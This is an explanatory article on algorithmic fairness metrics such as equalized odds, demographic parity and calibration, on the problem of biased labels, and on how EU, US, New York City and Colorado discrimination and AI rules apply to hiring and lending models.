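A perfect copy of the labels would satisfy all three requirements and show a 20-point difference under each, so testing the metrics only at perfect accuracy hides how the difference varies between them when predictions are imperfect. This variation matters in disputes like the one over COMPAS, where both sides relied on bias preserving metrics. Equal error rates, ProPublica's metric, would have pushed an imperfect score towards a smaller racial difference, while Northpointe's metric would not.

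The bias transforming class is even more mixed, because it contains every metric that a model can fail even when it copies the labels perfectly. Suppose 20% of men and 40% of women applying for a job have taken a career break, and a model rejects everyone who has taken one and accepts half of the remaining men and half of the remaining women. It selects 40% of men and 30% of women overall. If the company chooses career breaks as the relevant characteristic, the model satisfies conditional demographic parity exactly, although Wachter and colleagues describe career breaks as a gender-biased proxy for job performance. They admit that developers may choose characteristics that suit them, and recommend publishing the choice so that others can challenge it.

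### What the critics concede

Wachter and colleagues' objection applies only to metrics that guide decisions about people. For diagnosing and debugging a model, they consider both classes of metric acceptable and recommend testing with as many as possible. For instance, a gap in error rates can show that a model lacks good data on one group, even if nobody would use that metric to set the model's cut-offs.

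They also accept that a bias preserving metric may be the better choice for decisions when the existing disparities are acceptable. Reliable labels help meet this condition but are not always enough. If biopsies correctly show that cancer is more common in one group, doctors have good reason to treat more of its members. But if an exam correctly shows that fewer students in one group are well prepared, it is still an open question whether a university should take unequal schooling into account.

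Demographic parity can also cause harm. If past discrimination has left a group with lower salaries, a lender that equalizes approval rates may give loans to people who cannot repay them. Wachter and colleagues warn that this could bankrupt more members of the disadvantaged group and deepen the inequality the lender meant to reduce.

### Two assumptions about the true outcome

The disagreement over these metrics is partly about facts that the records do not contain. Friedler and colleagues named two opposing worldviews. One, "what you see is what you get", is the assumption that the labels are right. The other, "we're all equal", is the assumption that the true outcome is equally common in every group, so any difference between groups in the labels comes from faulty measurement.

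Yeom and Tschantz use disparity amplification to connect each worldview to a fairness criterion. A model amplifies disparity when its selection rates differ between groups by more than the true base rates do.

They say a worldview supports a criterion if two conditions hold whenever the worldview is true. First, every model that satisfies the criterion avoids amplification. Second, a model that predicts every true outcome correctly satisfies the criterion. The second condition rules out criteria that force a model to make mistakes.

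Equalized odds neither amplifies disparity nor forces errors if the labels are right, but it can amplify disparity if they are wrong. Demographic parity also does neither if the groups are truly equal, because a perfect model would then select the same share of each group, but it forces errors if the groups really differ.

This result explains how two people who both want to avoid amplification can recommend different criteria for the same data, but it does not establish which worldview is correct. They may also agree on the facts but disagree about which personal quality a decision should be based on. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, adopt a framework that separates people's innate potential from their developed abilities. Someone who thinks university places should reward potential can believe that all groups have equal potential, even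 if unequal schooling has made their present abilities differ.

A model can also be unfair without amplifying a disparity. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a model accepts exactly the qualified people in group A and exactly the unqualified people in group B. The selection rates are equal, so there is no amplification, yet the model is wrong about everyone in B. Yeom and Tschantz therefore treat amplification as a reason to suspect a model, but do not treat its absence as proof of fairness.

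A model can avoid amplification even if it selects people at random within each group. If 50% of A and 30% of B are qualified, a lottery that selects 50% of A and 30% of B stays within the limit. Yeom and Tschantz therefore add a stricter version. For a yes-or-no outcome, the permitted difference is the true difference multiplied by how much being qualified raises a person's chance of selection. With groups of equal size, the lottery selects 42.5% of qualified people and 38.3% of unqualified people. The permitted difference is then about 4.2% of 20 points, or less than one point, so the lottery's 20-point difference is too large.

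### A test for partly biased records

Both worldviews are extreme, and Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either is often true. Under their hybrid worldview, a share α of the recorded difference is real, and a model passes their test if its selection rates differ by at most α times the recorded difference.

The table shows how this limit applies to the first hiring example, where the recorded difference is 25 points. The adjusted model is the one that shortlisted 50% of men and 35% of women.

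| Share of the recorded difference that is real (α) | Largest permitted difference | Original model (27.5 points) | Model adjusted for equalized odds (15 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 points | Fails | Passes |
| 60% | 15 points | Fails | Passes |
| 40% | 10 points | Fails | Fails |
| 0% | 0 points | Fails | Fails |

The adjusted model therefore amplifies disparity only if less than 60% of the recorded difference is real. To judge whether it does, an auditor only needs evidence that α is above or below 60%.

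Setting α too low has a cost that Yeom and Tschantz can calculate. If 60% of the difference is real but the company uses 20%, the average of the model's accuracy for men and its accuracy for women cannot exceed

1 − ½ × (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.25 = 95%,

however good its features are. Demographic parity, which sets α to zero, would lower this ceiling to 92.5%.

Yeom and Tschantz suggest choosing α through social research and public dialogue. In the student data that Lenders collected, α was only about 20% (3.5 points out of 17.8). It can be calculated there only because the data include both labels.

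Another weakness of the test is that it uses the size of each difference but ignores its direction. A model that shortlisted 35% of men and 50% of women would get the same result as the adjusted model, even if men were more often suitable. The test also covers only selection rates, so a company still needs some evidence that the model selects the right people within each group.

### Hedden's case against equal error rates

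Some philosophers reject equalized odds even when every label is correct. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) describes people who are each given a random coin and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is marked with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It does not use the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

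In Room A, 12 people have coins that land heads 75% of the time and 8 have coins that land heads 12.5% of the time. In Room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. In the table, the coins are assumed to land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted to land heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
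| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |

The equalized odds gap is 30 points, although the base rates are equal and the algorithm seems perfectly fair to everyone. The algorithm also violates demographic parity and most other statistical criteria. Hedden examines 11 criteria and concludes that all except calibration within groups are unnecessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

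The error rates differ because room A contains clearer cases. If 30 people with coins that never land heads joined room B, its false positive rate would fall from 40% to 10%, even though the algorithm would treat the original 20 people the same way. A group's error rate thus depends partly on who belongs to it. The philosopher Robert Long also argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness, and he prefers calibration. He separately discusses the worry that arrest data overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

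Hedden's argument assumes correct labels, because it compares each prediction with how the coin actually landed. It shows that a gap in error rates need not be unfair, but it does not show that a model is fair because it passes a test on biased labels. Nor does it show that calibration is safe from such labels. Suppose someone records a random 40% of the heads in room B as tails. The 60% coins then appear to land heads 36% of the time and the 40% coins 24% of the time. A model that was given each person's room and learned these rates would be perfectly calibrated on the records, but it would predict tails for everyone in room B.

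Hedden grants that races and sexes, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression and influence people's features. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics accept the coin example but reply that the argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. They think some of the criteria Hedden rejects may be necessary for fairness in widely used systems.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions the special status of calibration. In ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration is enough to make a process unfairly biased. For example, an interviewer's score of 8 out of 10 might predict success slightly better for older candidates than for younger ones, but few people would call the interview unfair for that reason alone. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no clear reason to apply a different standard to algorithms.

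### Grant's defence of the criterion

The philosopher D. G. Grant defends a revised form of equalized odds as a requirement of procedural fairness. The usual version groups people by what happened later, such as whether they reoffended, while Grant's groups them by whether they were qualified for the more favourable option when the decision was made.

In the coin example, a person can count as qualified if their coin is more likely than not to land heads. The algorithm classifies everyone correctly by this standard, so its TPR is 100% and its FPR is 0% in both rooms. The 30-point gap came entirely from how the coins happened to land, which does not affect the error rates in Grant's version.

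Di Bello and O'Neil proposed a principle for criminal trials that has a similar appeal. Their principle is that an innocent defendant should not face a higher risk of wrongful conviction than other innocent defendants facing comparable charges. In hiring, the same principle means that qualified applicants from one group should not face a higher risk of rejection than qualified applicants from another.

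Grant also explains why such risks tend to fall on disadvantaged groups. Some accepted risk factors for reoffending effectively measure a person's economic opportunities. A court that relies on them will probably overestimate the danger from low-risk people with poor prospects, even though they pose no greater risk than low-risk people from richer backgrounds.

This defence is about the true outcome, so it doesn't justify testing a model against biased labels. In the hiring example, the model that copies the managers' marks passes an audit against those marks but fails Grant's version of equalized odds by 40 points. Grant's version is therefore not bias preserving with respect to the recorded labels, because a perfect copy of them can fail it.

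However, nobody can test the revised criterion directly, because real applicants do not come with labels for their chances of success. Grant accepts that people cannot always know whether a procedure is fair. Grant also leaves open exactly why fairness requires equal error rates. The revised criterion still conflicts with calibration in most cases where base rates differ.

According to *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, equalized odds can miss unfairness when a protected attribute has caused the differences in qualifications, even if the information about those qualifications is correct. For example, if discrimination at school leaves 50% of one group and 30% of another qualified for university, a model that admits every qualified applicant and no one else satisfies every version of equalized odds.

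Whether the university has then acted unfairly depends on what equality of opportunity requires. Weerts and colleagues distinguish a formal view, on which applicants deserve to be judged only by relevant criteria, from substantive views, on which they also deserve a real chance to become qualified. Equalized odds fits the formal view better. But someone who holds a substantive view need not blame the model. Hedden points out that the best remedy may be something other than changing the model, such as reparations, tax changes or different cut-offs applied to the same predictions.

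### Measuring a gap and forcing it to close

A metric that is useful for finding unfairness may stop being useful once developers train a model to satisfy it. Weerts and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They ask under what conditions enforcing the metric would be morally justified, using the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues as their main example.

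One condition, which equalized odds assumes, is that people with the same true outcome are, on average, equally deserving of the same prediction, whatever their group. Weerts and colleagues add that the effect of the decision also matters. In their lending example, a loan benefits someone who can repay it but harms someone who will default.

Equal false positive rates then mean that would-be defaulters in each group are equally likely to receive a harmful loan. Suppose a lender approves 10 of 100 would-be defaulters in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. The lender could remove the gap by approving 10 more in A, which would harm those 10 people without helping anyone in B. Philosophers call this levelling down. In the earlier hiring example, post-processing similarly removed a 20-point gap but increased the expected number of errors in both groups.

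Weerts and colleagues warn that even a record of late payment can be a biased label if clerks give men more time to pay than women, and that a disease may appear rarer in a group that doctors have often failed to diagnose. Enforcing equalized odds on such labels would not treat equally deserving people equally. They conclude that enforcing the criterion often fails to produce the fair distribution that motivated it and can harm the people it was meant to protect.

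This is a reason to check the effects of enforcement, not to ignore the gap. If a model wrongly rejects more qualified women than men because it has little data on women, better data could help them without harming anyone else. Randomly rejecting more qualified men would produce the same result on the metric but leave the women no better off.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. On this view, researchers should study the whole organization that uses a model. For example, even if a shortlist satisfied equalized odds against applicants' true qualifications, the managers who had undervalued women in the past could still reject them at the interview.

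## What discrimination law and audit rules require

A model that satisfies equalized odds can still break discrimination law. The main European and American discrimination rules compare how often groups receive a favourable decision, while newer AI rules require companies to examine their data or to inform the people affected. None of these rules limits the equalized odds gap.

The table shows how these rules apply to the copier from the hiring example, which accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B because managers overlooked 200 qualified people in B. It assumes that the law protects group B, as it would protect women or an ethnic minority.

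| Rules | What they examine | Result for the copier |
|---|---|---|
| EU law on indirect discrimination | Each group's share of favourable and unfavourable decisions | The company must justify the disparity |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Possible biases in the data | Depends on whether the company notices the managers' mistakes |
| US disparate impact law | Selection rates | B's rate is 60% of A's, below the usual benchmark of 80% |
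| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates | The company publishes the 60% figure, but no minimum applies |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Notices, documents and human review | There is no statistical test to fail |

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law bans two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, sex, age, disability, religion or sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height for a job, for example, applies to everyone but excludes more women than men. Neither kind requires intent, so a company can be liable for a disparity it knew nothing about. Wachter and colleagues expect most discrimination by AI to be indirect, because models rely on features that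 stand in for protected attributes.

A person who sues must first present enough evidence to make discrimination plausible (a prima facie case). The burden of proof then shifts to the company, which can deny that the disparity exists or try to justify it. A justification must pass the proportionality test, which requires that the company pursued a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. For example, a fire service can defend physical requirements on grounds of safety, even if they exclude more women. Under guidance from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, saving money by discriminating is not a legitimate aim, and a justification fails if an alternative would meet the aim without too much difficulty.

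The ban on direct discrimination rests on formal equality, which means treating like cases alike. The ban on indirect discrimination serves substantive equality, which also takes account of the disadvantages that groups start with. Wachter and colleagues place equalized odds with formal equality. The criterion treats people as alike when they have the same recorded label, so who counts as a like case depends on the managers' marks.

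Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law ultimately aims at substantive equality, citing a line of judgments from the European Court of Justice. Legal scholars disagree about what this aim requires, and Marc De Vos criticizes the court and the legislature for never defining it clearly. Still, he, Christa Tobler and Sandra Fredman infer from the ban on indirect discrimination that even organizations that did not cause the inequality have a limited duty to prevent such discrimination. Wachter and colleagues accept that no clear, general duty of this kind exists yet.

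### Whether a fairness metric can count as evidence

A claimant normally has to show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. Wachter and colleagues argue that this is easier when a company has used a bias-preserving metric in a field with a known history of unjustified inequality. An accurate model that satisfies such a metric will often reproduce the inequality in its training data. The claimant could therefore point to the historical disparity and the choice of metric, and the company would have to justify the result.

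The company might then struggle to show that its method was necessary. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a court could regard a bias-transforming metric as a less harmful way to achieve the same aim, because using one requires the company to choose openly which disparities to keep. They claim that bias-preserving metrics carry an avoidable legal risk, not that they are illegal.

They present this argument through a hypothetical court case, but the inference from a company's use of the metric to a disparity is weaker than it seems. Equalized odds allows a model to copy the labels but does not require it to, and dropping the metric would not make copying less likely. A claimant who can obtain the acceptance rates of a model that copies the labels does not need the argument, because the rates of 50% and 30% already show the disparity. The argument would help most when the company refuses to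 release those rates but has advertised the metric it uses.

The accuracy of the labels matters more at the justification stage. If the company says it aims to hire capable people, evidence of the managers' mistakes would undermine any claim that it needed to copy their marks, because the copier rejects 200 capable people in group B. A bank with accurate repayment records has a stronger defence, since refusing a loan that the applicant could not repay can benefit both the bank and the applicant. Wachter and colleagues leave open when a court should accept that defence.

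Their checklist for developers allows either class of metric for diagnosis and in fields without unjustified inequality. In other cases, the choice depends on the law that applies. Either class is acceptable if the law pursues only formal equality, but they recommend a bias-transforming metric if it pursues substantive equality. They also advise developers to assume that inequality exists unless someone has shown otherwise.

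### The shares that European courts compare

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, examined how European courts measure disadvantage. They found two tests, both of which compare the make-up of the people who got a favourable outcome under a rule with the make-up of those who got an unfavourable one. Let A be the protected group's share of the people with the favourable outcome, and D its share of those with the unfavourable one.

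- Demographic disparity exists if D > A.
- Negative dominance exists if D > 50% > A.

The copier accepts 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, so B makes up 37.5% of those accepted. It rejects 500 from A and 700 from B, so B makes up 58.3% of those rejected. Both tests show a disadvantage for B under the copier but not under the correct model, which accepts half of each group.

The second test, negative dominance, fails when the protected group is small. If group A had 5,000 applicants instead of 1,000, B would make up about 11% of those accepted and 22% of those rejected. B's members would be as likely to be rejected as before, but there would be no negative dominance because they would not be a majority of those rejected. Wachter and colleagues trace the test to early sex discrimination cases, where the protected group was about half of the population and the two tests led to the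 same result. They warn that it gives minorities less protection because they are minorities. A company could also exploit it by splitting women into ethnic subgroups, each too small to form a majority. Wachter and colleagues recommend that courts use demographic disparity instead.

The European Court of Human Rights considered Czech schools' use of standardized tests to place children in special schools in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Roma children made up between 50% and 90% of some classes in these schools, although Roma people were about 2% of the population. A model that predicted the test results perfectly would have satisfied equalized odds with those results as the labels, but it would have sent the same children to special schools.

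European courts have not settled on a threshold for either test. In cases that use negative dominance, they have typically looked for the protected group to make up 80% or 90% of the people disadvantaged. Judges also weigh the seriousness of the harm and the number of people affected, and they often prefer common knowledge to statistics. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and conclude that nobody could write it into software as a fixed rule. They do not want developers to set the limit of acceptable disparity by default, since developers have no democratic mandate.

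### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard statistic that courts, regulators and companies could all use as a starting point. It compares the protected group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, separately among people who have some relevant characteristic R in common, such as a qualification or a salary band. A disparity exists within such a category if the group's share of the people rejected is larger.

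Wachter and colleagues use the example of graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women, a difference far too large to be due to chance. However, women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. The next table shows women's share of those admitted and of those rejected in the six departments whose public figures Wachter and colleagues use.

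| Department | Women's share of those admitted | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 4% |
| C | 63% | 66% |
| D | 49% | 47% |
| E | 64% | 68% |
| F | 52% | 47% |
| All six, combined | 32% | 46% |
| All six, averaged by number of applicants | 42% | 40% |

When the departments are combined, women make up 46% of the people rejected and only 32% of those admitted, a clear disparity. Within departments, the difference is small and favours women in some and men in others. The last row averages the departmental figures, giving more weight to departments with more applicants, and shows a slight advantage for women. Negative dominance would not have detected the overall disparity, because women make up less than half of the people rejected.

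The last row clears the university only if the choice of department is an acceptable explanation. If the university had given too few places to the subjects that women preferred, comparing applicants within departments would hide the problem. Equalized odds has a more severe version of this weakness, because it treats the managers' marks as the explanation.

Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of characteristic to the courts. They also caution against testing every possible category, since some will show a disparity by chance. In a system that affects millions of people, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so they prefer to report the size of the difference. Their proposed statistic would give judges a common set of figures, which many claimants could not afford to produce themselves, but it cannot establish whether a disparity is illegal.

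### Data quality under the EU AI Act

Discrimination law applies after a decision has harmed someone, but the EU's AI Act also regulates how companies build high-risk systems, including tools for hiring and credit scoring. Its data governance provisions require providers to examine their data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and to take measures against them. A separate provision requires an appropriate level of accuracy. None of these provisions names a fairness metric. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report from 2021, describes equalized odds among other metrics, but it is guidance rather than law.

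In principle, the duty to examine data addresses the cause of label bias more directly than any comparison of outcomes, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* objects that the rules do not define which biases matter or what evidence would show that a provider had made enough effort. The accuracy requirement could even favour the wrong model, because the copier scores higher than the correct model when a provider tests both against the managers' marks.

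The paper proposes to fill this gap with a "data bias profile", a set of measurements that a company can make using only its own data. One is the difference between the groups' shares of the data. In the employment data from the paper's experiments, 89% of people are white and 11% are not, a difference of 78 percentage points. Another is how well a model can guess a person's group from the other features, measured by AUC. This was 0.68 for race in the employment data and almost 1 for gender in the chest X-rays.

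The measurement for label bias, called separation difference, is more complicated. The company trains a model on the recorded labels and checks how often it ranks a random person with a positive label above a random person with a negative one. It does this for four pairings and calculates

½ × [(A⁺ over B⁻) − (B⁺ over A⁻) + (A⁺ over A⁻) − (B⁺ over B⁻)],

where A⁺ stands for people in group A with a positive label, B⁻ for people in group B with a negative label, and so on. A positive result means that the model separates the labels better for the advantaged group, which the paper treats as a sign of label bias against the other. The measure responded as intended when the researchers flipped labels in their experiments.

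This works in the hiring example if the managers overlooked 200 of B's qualified applicants at random and the features reveal both who is qualified and who belongs to which group. The model learns that qualified people have a positive label always in A and 60% of the time in B. The first three pairings then equal 1. In the fourth, B's 300 recorded positives rank above the 500 unqualified people but tie with the 200 overlooked applicants. Counting each tie as half gives 600 out of 700, or 0.86, and the separation difference is about 0.07.

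If the features don't reveal group membership, the model gives every qualified person the same score. A⁺ over B⁻ then also falls to 0.86, and the two changes cancel to give zero. The result is also zero if the managers' mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, because a model that copies their decisions ranks every recorded positive above every recorded negative. The profile would then show no label bias in the data that produced a true gap of 40 points. Like equalized odds, the measure misses this bias because it relies on the biased labels. A provider trying in good faith to meet the duty would need evidence from outside the data, such as a second assessment of some rejected applicants.

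### Selection rates in the United States

Disparate impact in American law is roughly what EU law calls indirect discrimination. An employee starts by showing that a practice selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. The employer may defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but the employee can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

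In 1978, federal agencies issued guidelines that introduced a rough benchmark, the four-fifths rule. The rule treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The next table applies it to two equally qualified groups with recorded base rates of 50% and 30%.

| Model | Selected, A | Selected, B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
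| Equalized odds, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Equalized odds, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| Correct model | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The first three models satisfy equalized odds on the records, but only the least accurate of them reaches the benchmark. With these base rates, a model that satisfies equalized odds passes when

FPR + 0.3 × (TPR − FPR) ≥ 0.8 × [FPR + 0.5 × (TPR − FPR)],

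which simplifies to TPR ≤ 3 × FPR. Any more accurate model fails. The correct model passes the four-fifths rule and fails equalized odds, so an employer that tested both would get opposite advice from them.

An employer whose model fails the benchmark may defend it by showing that it predicts performance at work. If performance is measured by managers' ratings, a model that copies those ratings passes this check perfectly, even if the ratings are biased. The 1978 guidelines warned of possible bias in supervisors' ratings and told employers to examine any measure of performance for factors that would unfairly alter a group's scores. This requirement applies to the label itself, which an equalized odds audit assumes is correct.

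In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. This made the government less likely to act against employers. Employees could still bring their own cases, because Congress had written disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the order could not repeal it.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, comparing groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the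 median.

The auditor doesn't need labels and computes no error rates. The copier would have a ratio of 0.60, which might alert applicants and journalists, but the law sets no minimum. The audit can reveal a disparity that equalized odds would hide, but it doesn't show what caused it.

### Limits on correcting a gap by group

A company that finds a gap cannot always close it the way computer scientists recommend. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method sets a different cut-off for each group, so two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their sex or race.

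In the United States, a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court treated a hiring model as such a test, group-specific cut-offs would be illegal even where they reduced errors. Correcting the labels before training looks safer on this point because it would not involve different cut-offs.

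Testing a model can also create legal risk in the United States. An employer who knows a neutral practice is discriminatory and continues it might face a claim of intentional discrimination, according to the legal scholar Thomas Nachbar, whom Wachter and colleagues cite. In the EU, intent does not matter, so a company can't protect itself this way by remaining ignorant and has more reason to test.

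European law leaves more room for favouring a disadvantaged group. It allows limited positive action, such as an even split between Catholic and Protestant police officers in Northern Ireland. Positive action adjusts who receives the places. Wachter and colleagues instead want companies to choose fairer criteria for everyone, for instance by relying less on recommendation letters. In the hiring example, this could mean that managers stop marking people down for career breaks.

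### Colorado's retreat from a duty to prevent discrimination

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, which required users of AI systems to take various steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April. On May 14, the governor signed a replacement that repealed the law and re-enacted it with new requirements (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

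Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, in fields such as employment, lending, housing, education and insurance. Developers must describe a system's intended uses, the categories of data used to train it, and known limitations and risks. Companies must tell people that they use such a system, and they have 30 days after an unfavourable decision to explain the system's role. The act doesn't require a bias test or name a fairness metric.

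A developer who knew that the managers had undervalued group B would probably have to disclose this as a known limitation. But the act does not require anyone to look for such mistakes, so the company could comply while using the copier.

Rejected applicants gain two rights that might expose a wrong label. They can correct factual errors in their personal data, but this right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, and a manager's low mark is probably an opinion. They can also request a human review, as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not simply defer to the system. A review could reverse the rejection of some of B's 200 overlooked applicants, unless the reviewer shares the prejudice of the managers who marked them down.

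The act also exempts health care providers and other organizations covered by federal medical privacy law from most of its duties, except in employment decisions. A Colorado hospital that used medical cost as a label for illness, like the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, would mainly have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

Colorado's rules were still unsettled in the autumn of 2026. The state's Department of Law published interim draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they took effect. The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but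 the Chamber wanted a binding delay of at least a year. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January 1 as the act's starting date and described the act as narrower than the law it replaced, which the state had never put into effect.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's new duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to correct a violation. Applicants can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's existing laws, and neither compliance with the act nor the fact that a model made the decision is a defence. In these suits, the act makes developers and the companies that use their systems liable according to their share of the fault, and a contract cannot shift that liability from one to the other.
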